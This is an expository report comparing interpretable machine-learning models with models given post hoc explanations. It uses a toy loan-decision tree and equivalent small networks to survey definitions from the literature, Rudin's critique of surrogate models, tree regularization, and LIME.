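# Interpretable Models and Explained Models: What Experts Can Understand and What Laypeople Are Told

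## What is inside a trained model, and what is there to understand?

In machine learning, a computer works out a procedure from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. The resulting procedure is called a trained model. It takes in facts, such as a person's income and debts, and returns an answer, such as a forecast of whether that person will repay a loan. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models, and so does anyone who types a question into a chatbot.

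There are two ways to understand a trained model. A few people can follow the model's own steps. Everyone else has to rely on an explanation of its answers, from a person or another piece of software. Researchers call the first kind of model "interpretable" and the second "explained", though they disagree about where each word applies. Specialists may be able to follow a model even if the people it affects learn nothing about it, and people may get a smooth explanation of a model that no specialist can follow. How much there is to follow or explain depends on what the model contains.

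### From past loans to a rule

Engineers write every line of ordinary software, so anyone who wonders why it did something can step through the lines. In the podcast interview *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with trained models, which he thinks of as grown more than engineered. As Zednik (2019) describes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the model's general form, the learning algorithm and the data, but usually not the final values of the model's adjustable numbers. Zednik's example is a system for assessing loan risk, whose learning algorithm relates earlier applicants' income, age and home address to whether they repaid.

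An imaginary, much smaller lender has eight past loans on file. Some have a guarantor, someone who promised to pay if the borrower did not.

| Income | Guarantor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | no | defaulted |
| 22,000 | yes | repaid |
| 25,000 | yes | repaid |
| 28,000 | no | defaulted |
| 32,000 | no | repaid |
| 38,000 | no | repaid |
| 45,000 | yes | repaid |
| 60,000 | no | repaid |

Suppose the developer wants a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a final result. A common learning algorithm tries every available question on the file and keeps the one that best separates the repaid loans from the defaults. It uses entropy to measure how mixed the resulting groups are. For a group in which a share $p$ repaid, the entropy is $H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 0 when everyone repaid or everyone defaulted, and 1 when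 half repaid and half defaulted.

The whole file, with six of eight repaid, has an entropy of 0.81. Cutting it at an income of 30,000, midway between 28,000 and 32,000, leaves an upper group in which everyone repaid and a lower group split two against two, for an average of 0.50. Asking about the guarantor first leaves 0.61. The next best income cut, at 20,500, leaves 0.52, so the choice is a close one. The algorithm keeps the cut at 30,000 and then repeats the search inside the lower group, where the guarantor question separates the loans perfectly. Nothing remains to sort, and the lender, which grants a loan wherever the tree predicts repayment, has this:

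```
Income at least 30,000?
   Yes: grant
   No:  Is there a guarantor?
           Yes: grant
           No:  refuse
```

Suppose an applicant, Marta, earns 24,000 and has no guarantor. Her answers to the income and guarantor questions are both no, so the result is a refusal.

This is a toy example, but it is closer to real lending than it looks. The credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest using real applications for home-equity credit, and Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360* that their entry had just two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. This is only one dataset, and the rules may have come close to the best model more because the data limited how accurate any model could be than because short rules work well.

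### The same rule as a program and as a network

A programmer could write Marta's tree in one line:

```
grant = (income >= 30000) or guarantor
```

An algorithm can also find such a line from examples, and the result is then an induced program. One long-standing method, inductive logic programming, starts from background facts, examples of what should come out true and examples of what should come out false. It searches the possible sets of logical rules for one that yields as many of the true examples, and as few of the false ones, as it can. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, show it at work on a table of four people, one of them happy, from which such a system could learn that a person is happy if that person builds lego for a living and enjoys lego. In their notation the loan rule takes two lines, with the sign ":-" standing for "if":

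```
grant(A) :- income_at_least_30000(A).
grant(A) :- has_guarantor(A).
```

Programs of this kind can do more than classify cases. Another example program uses two rules to find the last letter of a word of any length. If nothing follows the first letter, that letter is the last one. Otherwise, the answer is the last letter of what follows.

Cropper and Dumančić note that a neural network learner, given the same table of four people, would produce a table of numbers. A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Training adjusts the weights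 and constants little by little to reduce the errors on the examples. A chatbot's network uses the same kind of arithmetic. It takes in words as lists of numbers and produces a score for each possible next word.

Three ReLU units can compute the loan rule if incomes are whole numbers and a guarantor counts as 1 and no guarantor as 0.

| Unit | Weight on income | Weight on guarantor | Constant | Weight into the final score |
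|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −29,999 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −30,000 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lender grants the loan if the final score is 1 or more. For Marta, unit A computes 24,000 − 29,999, which is negative, so it passes on 0. Unit B also passes on 0, and unit C adds nothing because she has no guarantor. Her score is 0, and the lender refuses the loan. For someone who earns 41,000 and has no guarantor, unit A passes on 11,001 and unit B passes on 11,000. The difference is 1, so the lender grants the loan. Units A and B together act as a switch that flips at 30,000, because subtracting B's output from A's always leaves 1 for incomes of 30,000 or above.

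These weights are round numbers because a person set them by hand. Training on the eight loans would almost certainly give less round ones, and could put the boundary anywhere between 28,000 and 32,000, since no loan in the file falls in that gap. Other networks can also behave the same way. For example, a single unit could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(30{,}000 - \text{income} - 30{,}000 \times \text{guarantor})$, with the lender refusing whenever the result is above zero. Marta's result is 6,000. Every applicant gets the same answer as before, but instead of two separate tests, this network computes a single shortfall in income. A guarantor counts as an extra 30,000 a year, which is enough to remove any shortfall.

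So a model's behaviour alone does not show what is inside it, and many models beyond this example can be converted from one form to the other. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that a three-layer network of a particular design can compute exactly what any given decision tree computes, with the tree's questions in the first layer and its results in the last. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that for every ReLU network in which numbers only flow forward, there is a tree that gives the same output on every input, though people may not be able to read that tree. Each path through the tree records which units are active and which are at zero, and ends in a simple linear formula for that case.

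### What Marta might ask

Marta's refusal can prompt several questions, and an answer to one of them may be no use for another.

She might want to know the rule that decides what happens to any applicant. The line of code answers that completely for someone who reads code. She might instead want to know why she was refused. Her income is under 30,000 and she has no guarantor, and the refusal required both. Or she might want to know what would change the decision, which is either another 6,000 of income or a guarantor.

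Some changes are impossible to make. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, imagines a 55-year-old who is refused a loan and learns that the bank would have approved it for someone aged 50. That may be true, but the applicant can't act on it as they could on advice to cancel some credit cards.

The tree does not show why the training data led to this rule, because it keeps no record of the eight loans. The file of those loans does show why. If the borrower with an income of 28,000 had repaid, the only default left would be the one at 19,000. A single question ("Income at least 20,500?") would then sort all eight loans, and the algorithm would stop there. Marta, whose income is 24,000, would get her loan. Her refusal therefore depends on a stranger's default years ago, which nobody could learn from the rule alone.

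Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, asks this kind of question for Nora, an imaginary job applicant rejected by an algorithm. How did the size and inclusiveness of the training data affect the decision? Would the result have differed if the designers had measured other things about her? Kasirzadeh observes that most earlier work on explanation methods had dealt with other matters, mainly which of a person's features affected the output.

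A person can know everything else about a rule and still not know whether it is a good one. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was really in the data, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively and more of them lived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. The rule and its origin were both clear, but it was a bad rule for that purpose. The loan tree is also hard to judge, because the lender's file covers only people who got a loan and doesn't show how rejected applicants would have done. And no one could decide from eight repayment records whether a lender ought to favour applicants who have a solvent friend or relative.

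### The officer, the engineer and the applicant

Which of these questions comes up depends a good deal on who is asking. For most purposes, it is enough to consider three people. The loan officer who handles Marta's application knows lending, the engineer who maintains the model knows how models work, and Marta may know neither.

The officer wants to check that a recommendation is sound before acting on it. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) suggest that she might do this by looking at past applicants who resemble the present one and had the same result, while a refused applicant would want a few factors to work on. In Zednik's example, the model outputs a risk score of 0.794. The back-office employee who decides on the loan must know that this means high risk, but need not know which internal numbers produced it. The engineer needs those numbers because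 her job is to change them. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) add other people, including the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model and the regulator who may audit it.

The explanation a person needs depends on what they plan to do next as well as on their job. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 people who design AI products at IBM. One of them, who worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries, said its users need to know the reason for a delay because it determines their next step. They can do nothing about the weather, but a phone call may fix a small problem.

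These people have conflicting interests. The lender may worry, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, that an applicant who understands the system well will game it. In Lipton's example from credit scoring, a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and keeping her spending the same, without becoming any better able to repay. Telling Marta what would change the answer can therefore make the rule worse at predicting who repays.

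### One decision or all of them

Understanding a model can be local, which means following how it reached one decision, or global, which means grasping how it behaves over all the inputs it might receive. The 2021 paper on *AI Explainability 360* describes a financial institution that asked IBM's researchers for help with both kinds of question. The institution wanted to know which features generally matter most to a model's decisions, which is a global question. It also wanted to know what drove the decision on a certain input, what small change would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs get the same result, which the researchers count as local questions.

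A person can easily understand a single decision without understanding the model as a whole, or the reverse. The applicant who earns 41,000 can follow her own case perfectly, since it ended at the first question, without ever learning that guarantors can matter. An executive at the lender might know that income matters most overall, but not why somebody earning 22,000 got a loan last week.

In the loan tree, it is easy to go from following one decision to understanding the whole model. Two yes-or-no questions allow four kinds of applicant, three of which get the loan, and anyone can keep that in mind while tracing Marta's path. In a tree with thousands of branches, a person might still trace her path in a few minutes but learn almost nothing about what happens to other applicants.

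## How does an interpretable model differ from a model that comes with an explanation?

Almost anyone could follow the two questions in the loan tree, but the lender could still keep the tree to itself and send Marta a refusal without reasons. So an applicant may learn nothing about a model even if she could follow it.

### A possible reader and an actual recipient

Calling a model interpretable means that a person of some stated kind could follow how it gets from input to output, given the model itself and enough time. Nobody needs to have done so, and the loan tree would be just as interpretable if the engineer had saved the file and never opened it.

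Calling a system interpretable is incomplete without specifying the kind of person who can interpret it, so Tomsett and colleagues would ask "to whom" it is interpretable. They mention an earlier proposal to measure interpretability by how well a chosen person or machine performs a specific task. By that measure, the loan tree might score very well for an officer predicting the next ten decisions but badly for one judging whether the rule is fair.

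An explanation, by contrast, is an account of a decision, or of how the model behaves in general, that a person or piece of software has actually given to somebody. A researcher could test whether the tree is interpretable to loan officers by giving it to a few of them and asking them to work out some new cases, but would have to look at Marta's letter to find out whether she got an explanation.

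### Four ways to refuse Marta

Suppose the lender replaces the tree with a neural network that uses 200 facts from each applicant's records and has 50,000 weights. The network does the same kind of arithmetic as the three-unit network, but even the engineer can't tell what most of its units contribute. The lender now has two models, and it can give reasons or withhold them with either one.

When the lender uses the tree and gives reasons, it writes to Marta that it refuses applicants who earn under 30,000 and have no guarantor, and that both conditions apply to her. The engineer can check this letter against the tree in seconds. Marta could check it too if the lender enclosed the tree.

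Suppose Marta is turned down using the same tree but is given no reasons. Anyone who opens the file can follow the tree, and she probably could too if she saw it, so her problem is access. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary. A secret two-question tree is a black box only in the proprietary sense. It is less confusing to call it interpretable to most people and opaque to Marta, who hasn't seen it. Rudin also writes that inherently interpretable models provide their own explanations. That is true for a reader who has the model in front of her, but anyone else needs somebody to send it or describe it.

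The engineer can't read the network, so she tests it by changing Marta's facts one at a time and recording the new score. Say the network approves anyone who scores at least 0.50 and gives Marta 0.38. With an income of 30,000 she would get 0.52, with a guarantor instead she would get 0.61, and no other single change makes much difference. The lender then sends her nearly the same letter as before, saying that the main reasons were her low income and lack of a guarantor. This time the letter gives a post hoc explanation, because it comes from a procedure separate from the computation it describes. Marta is better informed than she was when a readable tree turned her down without giving reasons. But the engineer has tried only single changes for one applicant, so she doesn't know what happens when two facts change together, or which facts will matter for the next person.

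If the lender uses the network and gives no reasons, Marta learns nothing, and nobody at the lender could follow the decision either. A lender that uses the tree can give her the reasons by sending a page it already has. With the network, someone would first have to produce an explanation and then check whether it is correct.

Where a model falls among these cases depends on the reader. An engineer can read the three-unit network by doing the sums and seeing that two of the units work together as a switch. A loan officer who has never heard of a ReLU sees a table of numbers. The definitions in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) allow for this difference, since a model can be a "glass box" for developers, for domain experts or for non-expert users.

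### What following a model can mean

Lipton offers a more exact way to describe a model that a person "could follow." He distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else a person can learn from the model. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the algorithm that trained it.

Lipton calls a model as a whole simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output. People can disagree about how long is reasonable, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep that disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 14 hours for the lender's 50,000 weights, and people could argue about whether that is reasonable. A network with 100 billion weights would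 take more than 3,000 years. Lipton also says that a model's form alone doesn't make it interpretable, whether it is a deep decision tree, a long rule list or a weighted sum with a great many inputs.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. The loan tree easily meets this requirement. The three-unit network meets it less well, even though anyone can work through it with a pocket calculator. Unit A computes income minus 29,999, a figure lenders have no use for and which makes sense only together with unit B. A simple weighted sum can also fail if its inputs are so heavily processed that nobody can say what a weight refers to.

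Even a weight with a plain label can mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. People at high risk are presumably more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without those inputs links vaccination to a higher risk of flu.

The remaining kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For linear models, which are weighted sums of their inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on unseen data. In 2016, Lipton contrasted this with deep neural networks, whose training worked very well in practice but was not guaranteed to work on a new problem. A model can have this kind of transparency without the others, because an engineer may know precisely how training will proceed and still be unable to follow the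 enormous formula it produces.

Post hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures of what a network has learned, simpler models fitted around one decision, and similar past cases. Lipton points out that people can explain themselves only in this way. A human loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody can step through the workings of her brain, and the process that produced the reasons may differ from the one that led to the decision. If we accept her reasons anyway, it is hard to argue that post hoc explanations are worthless in general, but they can be wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, describes the first model's strategy in words. Those descriptions may be plausible and still misrepresent how the first model decides.

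Lipton admits that his division isn't absolute, because some post hoc methods try to establish what individual parameters do, which is a question about transparency. His practical advice is sounder than the division itself. He recommends that anyone who claims a model is transparent say in which sense and show it directly, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

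### Other meanings of the same two words

Ten years later, specialists still don't agree on the vocabulary. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers with experience of explaining software that processes language, and asked them to define "explainability" and "interpretability". Seven treated the words as interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with understanding the model, including its inner workings. At least two of the seven who treated the words as interchangeable must also have connected explainability with outputs, since there were only 15 participants.

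Interviews with fifteen people can't show how common either habit is. The interviewers contacted 94 experts, 14 of whom expressed interest, and found the fifteenth interviewee through a referral. The paper reports that researchers varied more in their usage than practitioners did, but it counts ten industry interviewees in one place and nine in another, so that comparison deserves little weight. Still, the interviewers chose these people for their knowledge of the subject, so inexperience doesn't explain why they disagreed.

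Published definitions conflict as well. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use "interpretable" to cover every approach, including post hoc methods. Rudin reserves it for a model whose designers have constrained its form to make it either useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. A lender, for instance, might know that extra income never makes repayment less likely, and require the model's predictions to be consistent with that. Rudin thinks there can be no single definition because domains differ. She says an "explanation" is usually a second model that imitates the first, and she opposes relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions.

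Broniatowski (2021) defines explanation and interpretation differently in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Broniatowski also applies this distinction to a rejected rental applicant. An explanation would put her details into an equation with fitted coefficients and show that the result falls below a threshold. An interpretation would be that she has no rental history and needs to build one, which she can understand without knowing anything about machine learning.

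Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use the words differently, tying interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to its scientific content. Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. A layer of an image network is interpretable but not explainable if researchers can display the patterns it responds to but can't relate them to anything in physics. In *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), by contrast, explainability provides insights, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about the domain.

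Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity doesn't make a model any less explainable. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. The network's answer can be deduced from all its weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the most probable class wins. On a long-established account of scientific explanation, deducing a result from laws and observed facts explains it. A bigger network makes the list longer and the explanation harder to understand, but the answer still follows. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand, for example by restricting it to a single patient.

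Two other definitions are closer to ordinary speech. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, defines interpretability as the degree to which people understand a trained model, and focuses on the function the model computes. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretation as what an observer does to make sense of things, and explanation as what one party communicates to another. Zhong also groups earlier writers by how they relate the two terms. Some hold that a transparent model can explain its outputs by default, some hold that explainable models are always interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and some make no distinction.

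| Source | Interpretability or interpretation | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Several separate ideas, including transparency and post hoc accounts | Useful information about a model that need not show how it works |
| Rudin | A form constrained to be useful to someone or to fit the domain | Usually a second model that imitates a black box |
| Murdoch and colleagues | A heading for both model-based and post hoc methods | Post hoc methods fall under interpretation |
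| Broniatowski | What an output means for a user's purposes | How the mechanism produced the output |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Grasp of a model's structure and workings | A link from that grasp to scientific knowledge |
| *Explainable AI (XAI)* | How far insights make sense to their audience | Insights given to an audience that needs them |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Turning an explanation into a more understandable one | An account from which the output follows, however complex |
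| Räz | Degree of understanding of the function a model computes | Mostly an account of a single prediction |
| Zhong | How far an observer can make sense of something | The capacity to build and communicate an account |

### Which disagreements go beyond words

In its letter, the lender gives Marta's income and her lack of a guarantor as its reasons. Broniatowski would probably call the letter an interpretation because it gives her something to act on. Erasmus and colleagues would also call it an interpretation, but because it is a shorter and easier version of a full explanation. Zhong would call it an explanation. All of them could agree on what is in the letter, how the lender arrived at it and what Marta can do with it, so this part of the dispute is about which word to use.

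Some apparent agreements and conflicts also disappear when one paper's terms are translated into another's. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) imagines a rule by which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply the rule, but it fits nothing that people know about the weather. The paper rates it high in "syntactic" and low in "epistemic" interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues would call it interpretable but unexplainable, which means much the same thing.

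They also claim that, in general, explainable models that aren't interpretable do not exist, which seems to rule out the network with reasons. But as they use the terms, a person explains a model only after interpreting at least part of it, and partial interpretation includes testing how an opaque model responds to different conditions, as the engineer did by varying Marta's details. They are right that anyone who writes an honest explanation must first have learned something about the model. That doesn't mean the person who reads the explanation could follow the model, or that anyone could follow all of it.

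Other differences would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Suppose the lender's engineers constrain the 50,000-weight network so that it never lowers a score when income rises. Rudin places such lightly constrained models on a spectrum that runs up to full transparency. The constraint is useful because it guarantees that a pay rise can't count against Marta, but it doesn't make the rest of the network easier to follow. A regulator who accepted only interpretable models would still have to decide whether to allow this one, whatever it was called.

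It also matters whether interpretability means understanding the function a model computes or its internal workings. For any given applicant, the loan tree and the two small networks give the same answer, so understanding the tree is enough to understand all three if only the function matters. It isn't enough if the workings matter, because one network contains a switch at 30,000 and the other computes a shortfall. Räz chooses the function, partly because people can't challenge a model's predictions without knowing what they are, and considers the workings only where they help. Knowing the function is probably enough for Marta, but an engineer who has to repair one of the networks needs to know which one she has.

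The claim that complexity doesn't affect explainability raises the question of whether an account can be an explanation if its recipient can't understand it. Some philosophers say it can't, because an explanation has to suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that nobody can understand something without having an explanation of it, but that people often have explanations they don't yet understand, as is normal when learning. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it makes every network of this sort explainable, whatever its size, so calling one "explainable" is very weak praise. It would also let a lender fulfil a duty to explain by sending Marta 50,000 numbers.

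Loose usage causes practical problems. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* accuses defenders of the field of using the ambiguity to stay flexible when critics evaluate their methods. That is a hostile reading, but people can also misunderstand each other without any bad faith. A vendor may call a network explainable because its software generates letters to applicants, and a bank may buy it believing that its own staff will be able to follow the decisions.

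In this report, a model is interpretable to a particular kind of person if that person could follow the model's own workings, rather than those of a substitute model or an account of it. A constraint on the model's form makes it more interpretable only to the extent that it helps that person. An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. This usage is close to Zhong's, but Zhong also speaks of interpreting events and accounts, while here only models are interpretable.

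On these definitions, Marta can receive an explanation that she doesn't understand, or one that is false. If the engineer had drawn the wrong conclusions from her tests on the network, the lender's letter would still be an explanation, and Marta would have no way to tell it from a correct one.

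## How far must an explanation match what the model computes?

Marta depends on the lender to get its reasons right. Rudin argues that a lender using a black box can't guarantee this, so she opposes relying on explanations of black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin mainly criticizes surrogate models, which are simpler models that developers fit to a black box's answers and then read in its place. If a surrogate matched the black box completely, Rudin argues, developers could discard the black box and use the readable surrogate instead. A surrogate kept alongside the original must therefore be wrong about the black box in some cases. If people can't be certain whether it is right about a given case, they can't trust it, and so they have no grounds to trust the black box either. Rudin concludes that when a mistake can deny someone a loan or their freedom, developers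 should build a readable model in the first place.

A perfect, readable surrogate would make the model unnecessary. For example, a lender that had both the loan tree and the three-unit network, which always agree, would have no reason to keep the network. But some perfect copies aren't readable, such as the trees that exactly match large ReLU networks.

An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. The statement that the loan tree refuses applicants with an income under 30,000 and no guarantor is true without exception, though it leaves out everyone else. Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" holds for explanations meant to reproduce all of a model's answers, but not for true statements about part of a model. With the 50,000-weight network, however, somebody would have to establish that such a statement has no exceptions, and the engineer's handful of tests can't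 do that.

### The cases where a surrogate disagrees

Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, so she thinks people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. Her conclusion about the black box goes too far if it means that the black box is probably bad, because the surrogate gives no evidence either way. The black box may be right in exactly the cases where the surrogate disagrees with it.

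Developers can try to reduce the disagreement by training the network to be easy to imitate. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, call their way of doing this tree regularization. They fit a decision tree to the network's yes-or-no answers and count how many questions the tree asks about an average case. Training then tries to minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{average number of questions},$$

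where the developer chooses $\lambda$. A larger value favours networks that a short tree can imitate, possibly at some cost in accuracy. Ordinary training works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the total, which it can't do for the number of questions in a tree. Wu and colleagues got around this by training another small network to estimate that number from the main network's weights.

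They tested the method on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, records of 53,236 patients with HIV, and speech recordings. The fitted trees' predictions matched the networks' in 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the prediction task.

A specialist in sepsis treatment read two of the trees. One predicted which patients would need mechanical ventilation, and he found it sensible because it used measures of breathing. The other, which predicted deaths in hospital, gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it. This odd result led to hypotheses about how facts missing from the records had affected training, so the tree was useful to him.

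However, agreement was lowest for hospital deaths, at 81%, though Wu and colleagues measured it on a smaller network than the one behind the tree he read. The strange pattern may have come from the network or from a mistake in the tree's imitation of it, and reading the tree more closely would not have shown which.

Whether a reader can tell which cases make up the remaining 19% depends on what she has access to. An engineer with both models can run any patient through both and see whether they agree. A hospital could use this check to withhold the tree's explanation whenever the two answers differ. Rudin's worry about not knowing which explanations are wrong is therefore less serious for people with access to both models, at least where wrong explanations come with wrong answers. A doctor who has only a printout of the tree knows that the answers differ in about one case in five, but she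 can't check whether her patient is one of them.

The average agreement between a surrogate and a network can also hide where they disagree. Suppose the network refuses loans to 100 out of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that grants every loan would agree with it 90% of the time but would be wrong about every refusal. Someone who wanted to explain the refusals would need to know how often the two models agree on those 100 applicants.

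An arithmetic procedure can be highly accurate and still fail on rare cases. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example of 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through every digit. Such carries occur in only 0.002% of sums of two five-digit numbers, so a procedure that failed on all of them could still be right 99.998% of the time. The paper therefore proposes that developers identify and test all the edge cases, and show very high accuracy, before they call a model "known-good".

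A reader also needs to know which cases an explanation covers. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) point out that an explanation of one decision doesn't show whether the same logic applies to a similar case. They train the network so that a separate small tree fits each group that experts already recognize, such as surgical and non-surgical patients. A doctor then knows which tree is meant for which patient, though each tree is still an approximation.

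### The right answer for the wrong reason

A surrogate and a black box may give the same answer about Marta but base it on different facts. Comparing their answers wouldn't reveal this.

Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores. That model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to combine its inputs in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model did. A surrogate could predict the scores quite accurately from race even if COMPAS computes them from other facts.

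She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The new name would help, because a trend can be important without describing the computation. If a tool gives higher scores to Black defendants, a court should know that whether or not race is an input. But if the tool used only a defendant's age and record, telling him that his score is high because he is Black would be false, and he would probably challenge the use of race instead of the factors that produced his score.

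An account can also be correct but explain very little. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that an image network relies on. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps show where the network finds its evidence, but not how the same part of the picture can count towards both a dog and a musical instrument.

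### Whether a readable model is available

Rudin's advice to build a readable model is easiest to follow when that model would be just as accurate. She reports that a model with three short rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 facts about each person. The shorter model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the facts they enter, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

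Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the results, finding problems in the data and correcting them. Interpretability therefore improved accuracy in that project, contrary to the usual assumption that people must give up accuracy to get it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

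This evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages, debts and past convictions. Wu and colleagues found that on the hospital records, ordinary decision trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than their tree-regularized networks. This result is less favourable to Rudin, but it covers only one type of readable model, and a different type might have done better. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains for images, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

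For a loan or bail decision, the lender or court should at least have to try a readable model before defending a black box. But no one has a readable model that can do what a chatbot does, so people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer have to study the network or settle for an explanation of it.

### What an explanation can safely leave out

Some critics of post hoc methods go further than Rudin and say that these methods give people only "ersatz understanding". As Fleisher (2022) presents their objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, an explanation model probably can't give anyone much understanding, because it both computes something different from the original model and matches its answers imperfectly. Fleisher accepts that explanation models have these faults but denies that the conclusion follows, because many good scientific models have them too.

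One of his examples is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure, volume, quantity and temperature of a gas. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. No real gas is like that, and physicists have a more accurate equation, but students who learn the simple law still come to understand something about gases. Another example is a model of why vampire bats share food, which assumes an infinite number of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions are false of real bats, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing.

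Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. Fleisher argues that LIME, an influential method for explaining single decisions, relies on them too. To explain why Marta's application was refused, LIME would make many altered copies of it and have the network score each one. It would then fit a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving most importance to the copies that resemble her real application. The lender could show her the weights as a bar chart.

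The network doesn't compute a weighted sum, but Fleisher thinks pretending it does can help in the same ways as idealizations in science. The sum is simple enough to follow. It sets the influence of minor facts to zero, so they don't distract from the important ones. It also focuses on small changes, which an applicant is more likely to be able to make.

An explanation can sometimes be useful without exactly matching what the model computes. Fleisher describes an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, because snow and wolves happened to appear together in the training pictures. Developers who learned this had good reason not to trust the classifier on new pictures, even if LIME's explanation was only approximate.

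Marta's case shows how the same simplification can be harmless or harmful. In the engineer's tests, increasing her income by 6,000 to 30,000 raised her score from 0.38 to 0.52, and adding a guarantor instead raised it to 0.61. Suppose a weighted sum therefore adds 0.14 for the income and 0.23 for the guarantor, predicting 0.75 for both changes together. The real network might give only 0.63, because income hardly matters once she has a guarantor. If Marta wants to know whether both changes would get her the loan, this error makes no difference, since both scores are well above the 0.50 she needs.

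Suppose Marta asks exactly how much more she needs to earn. The weighted sum spreads the 0.14 evenly over the 6,000, so it predicts that another 5,150 would be enough. But the network's score might stay at 0.38 until her income reaches 30,000 and then jump. Marta could find a job that pays 29,150, apply again and get another refusal, even though the weighted sum correctly showed which facts mattered.

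An explanation can therefore leave out or distort whatever makes no difference to the question someone is asking. To use it safely, people also need to know where it stops being accurate. Physicists know this about the ideal gas law, as Fleisher himself says. People who use LIME often don't know its limits for the model in front of them, and this is the weakest part of the comparison between the two.

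Fleisher also admits that different methods can disagree. LIME and another method, SHAP, may pick out different facts as most important for the same decision, and some methods give unreliable results when someone tries to fool them. He regards these as problems for a young field to solve and claims only that nothing rules out success in principle. That is a good answer to the claim that post hoc explanations can never help, but it gives a lender little reason to trust the chart on its screen.

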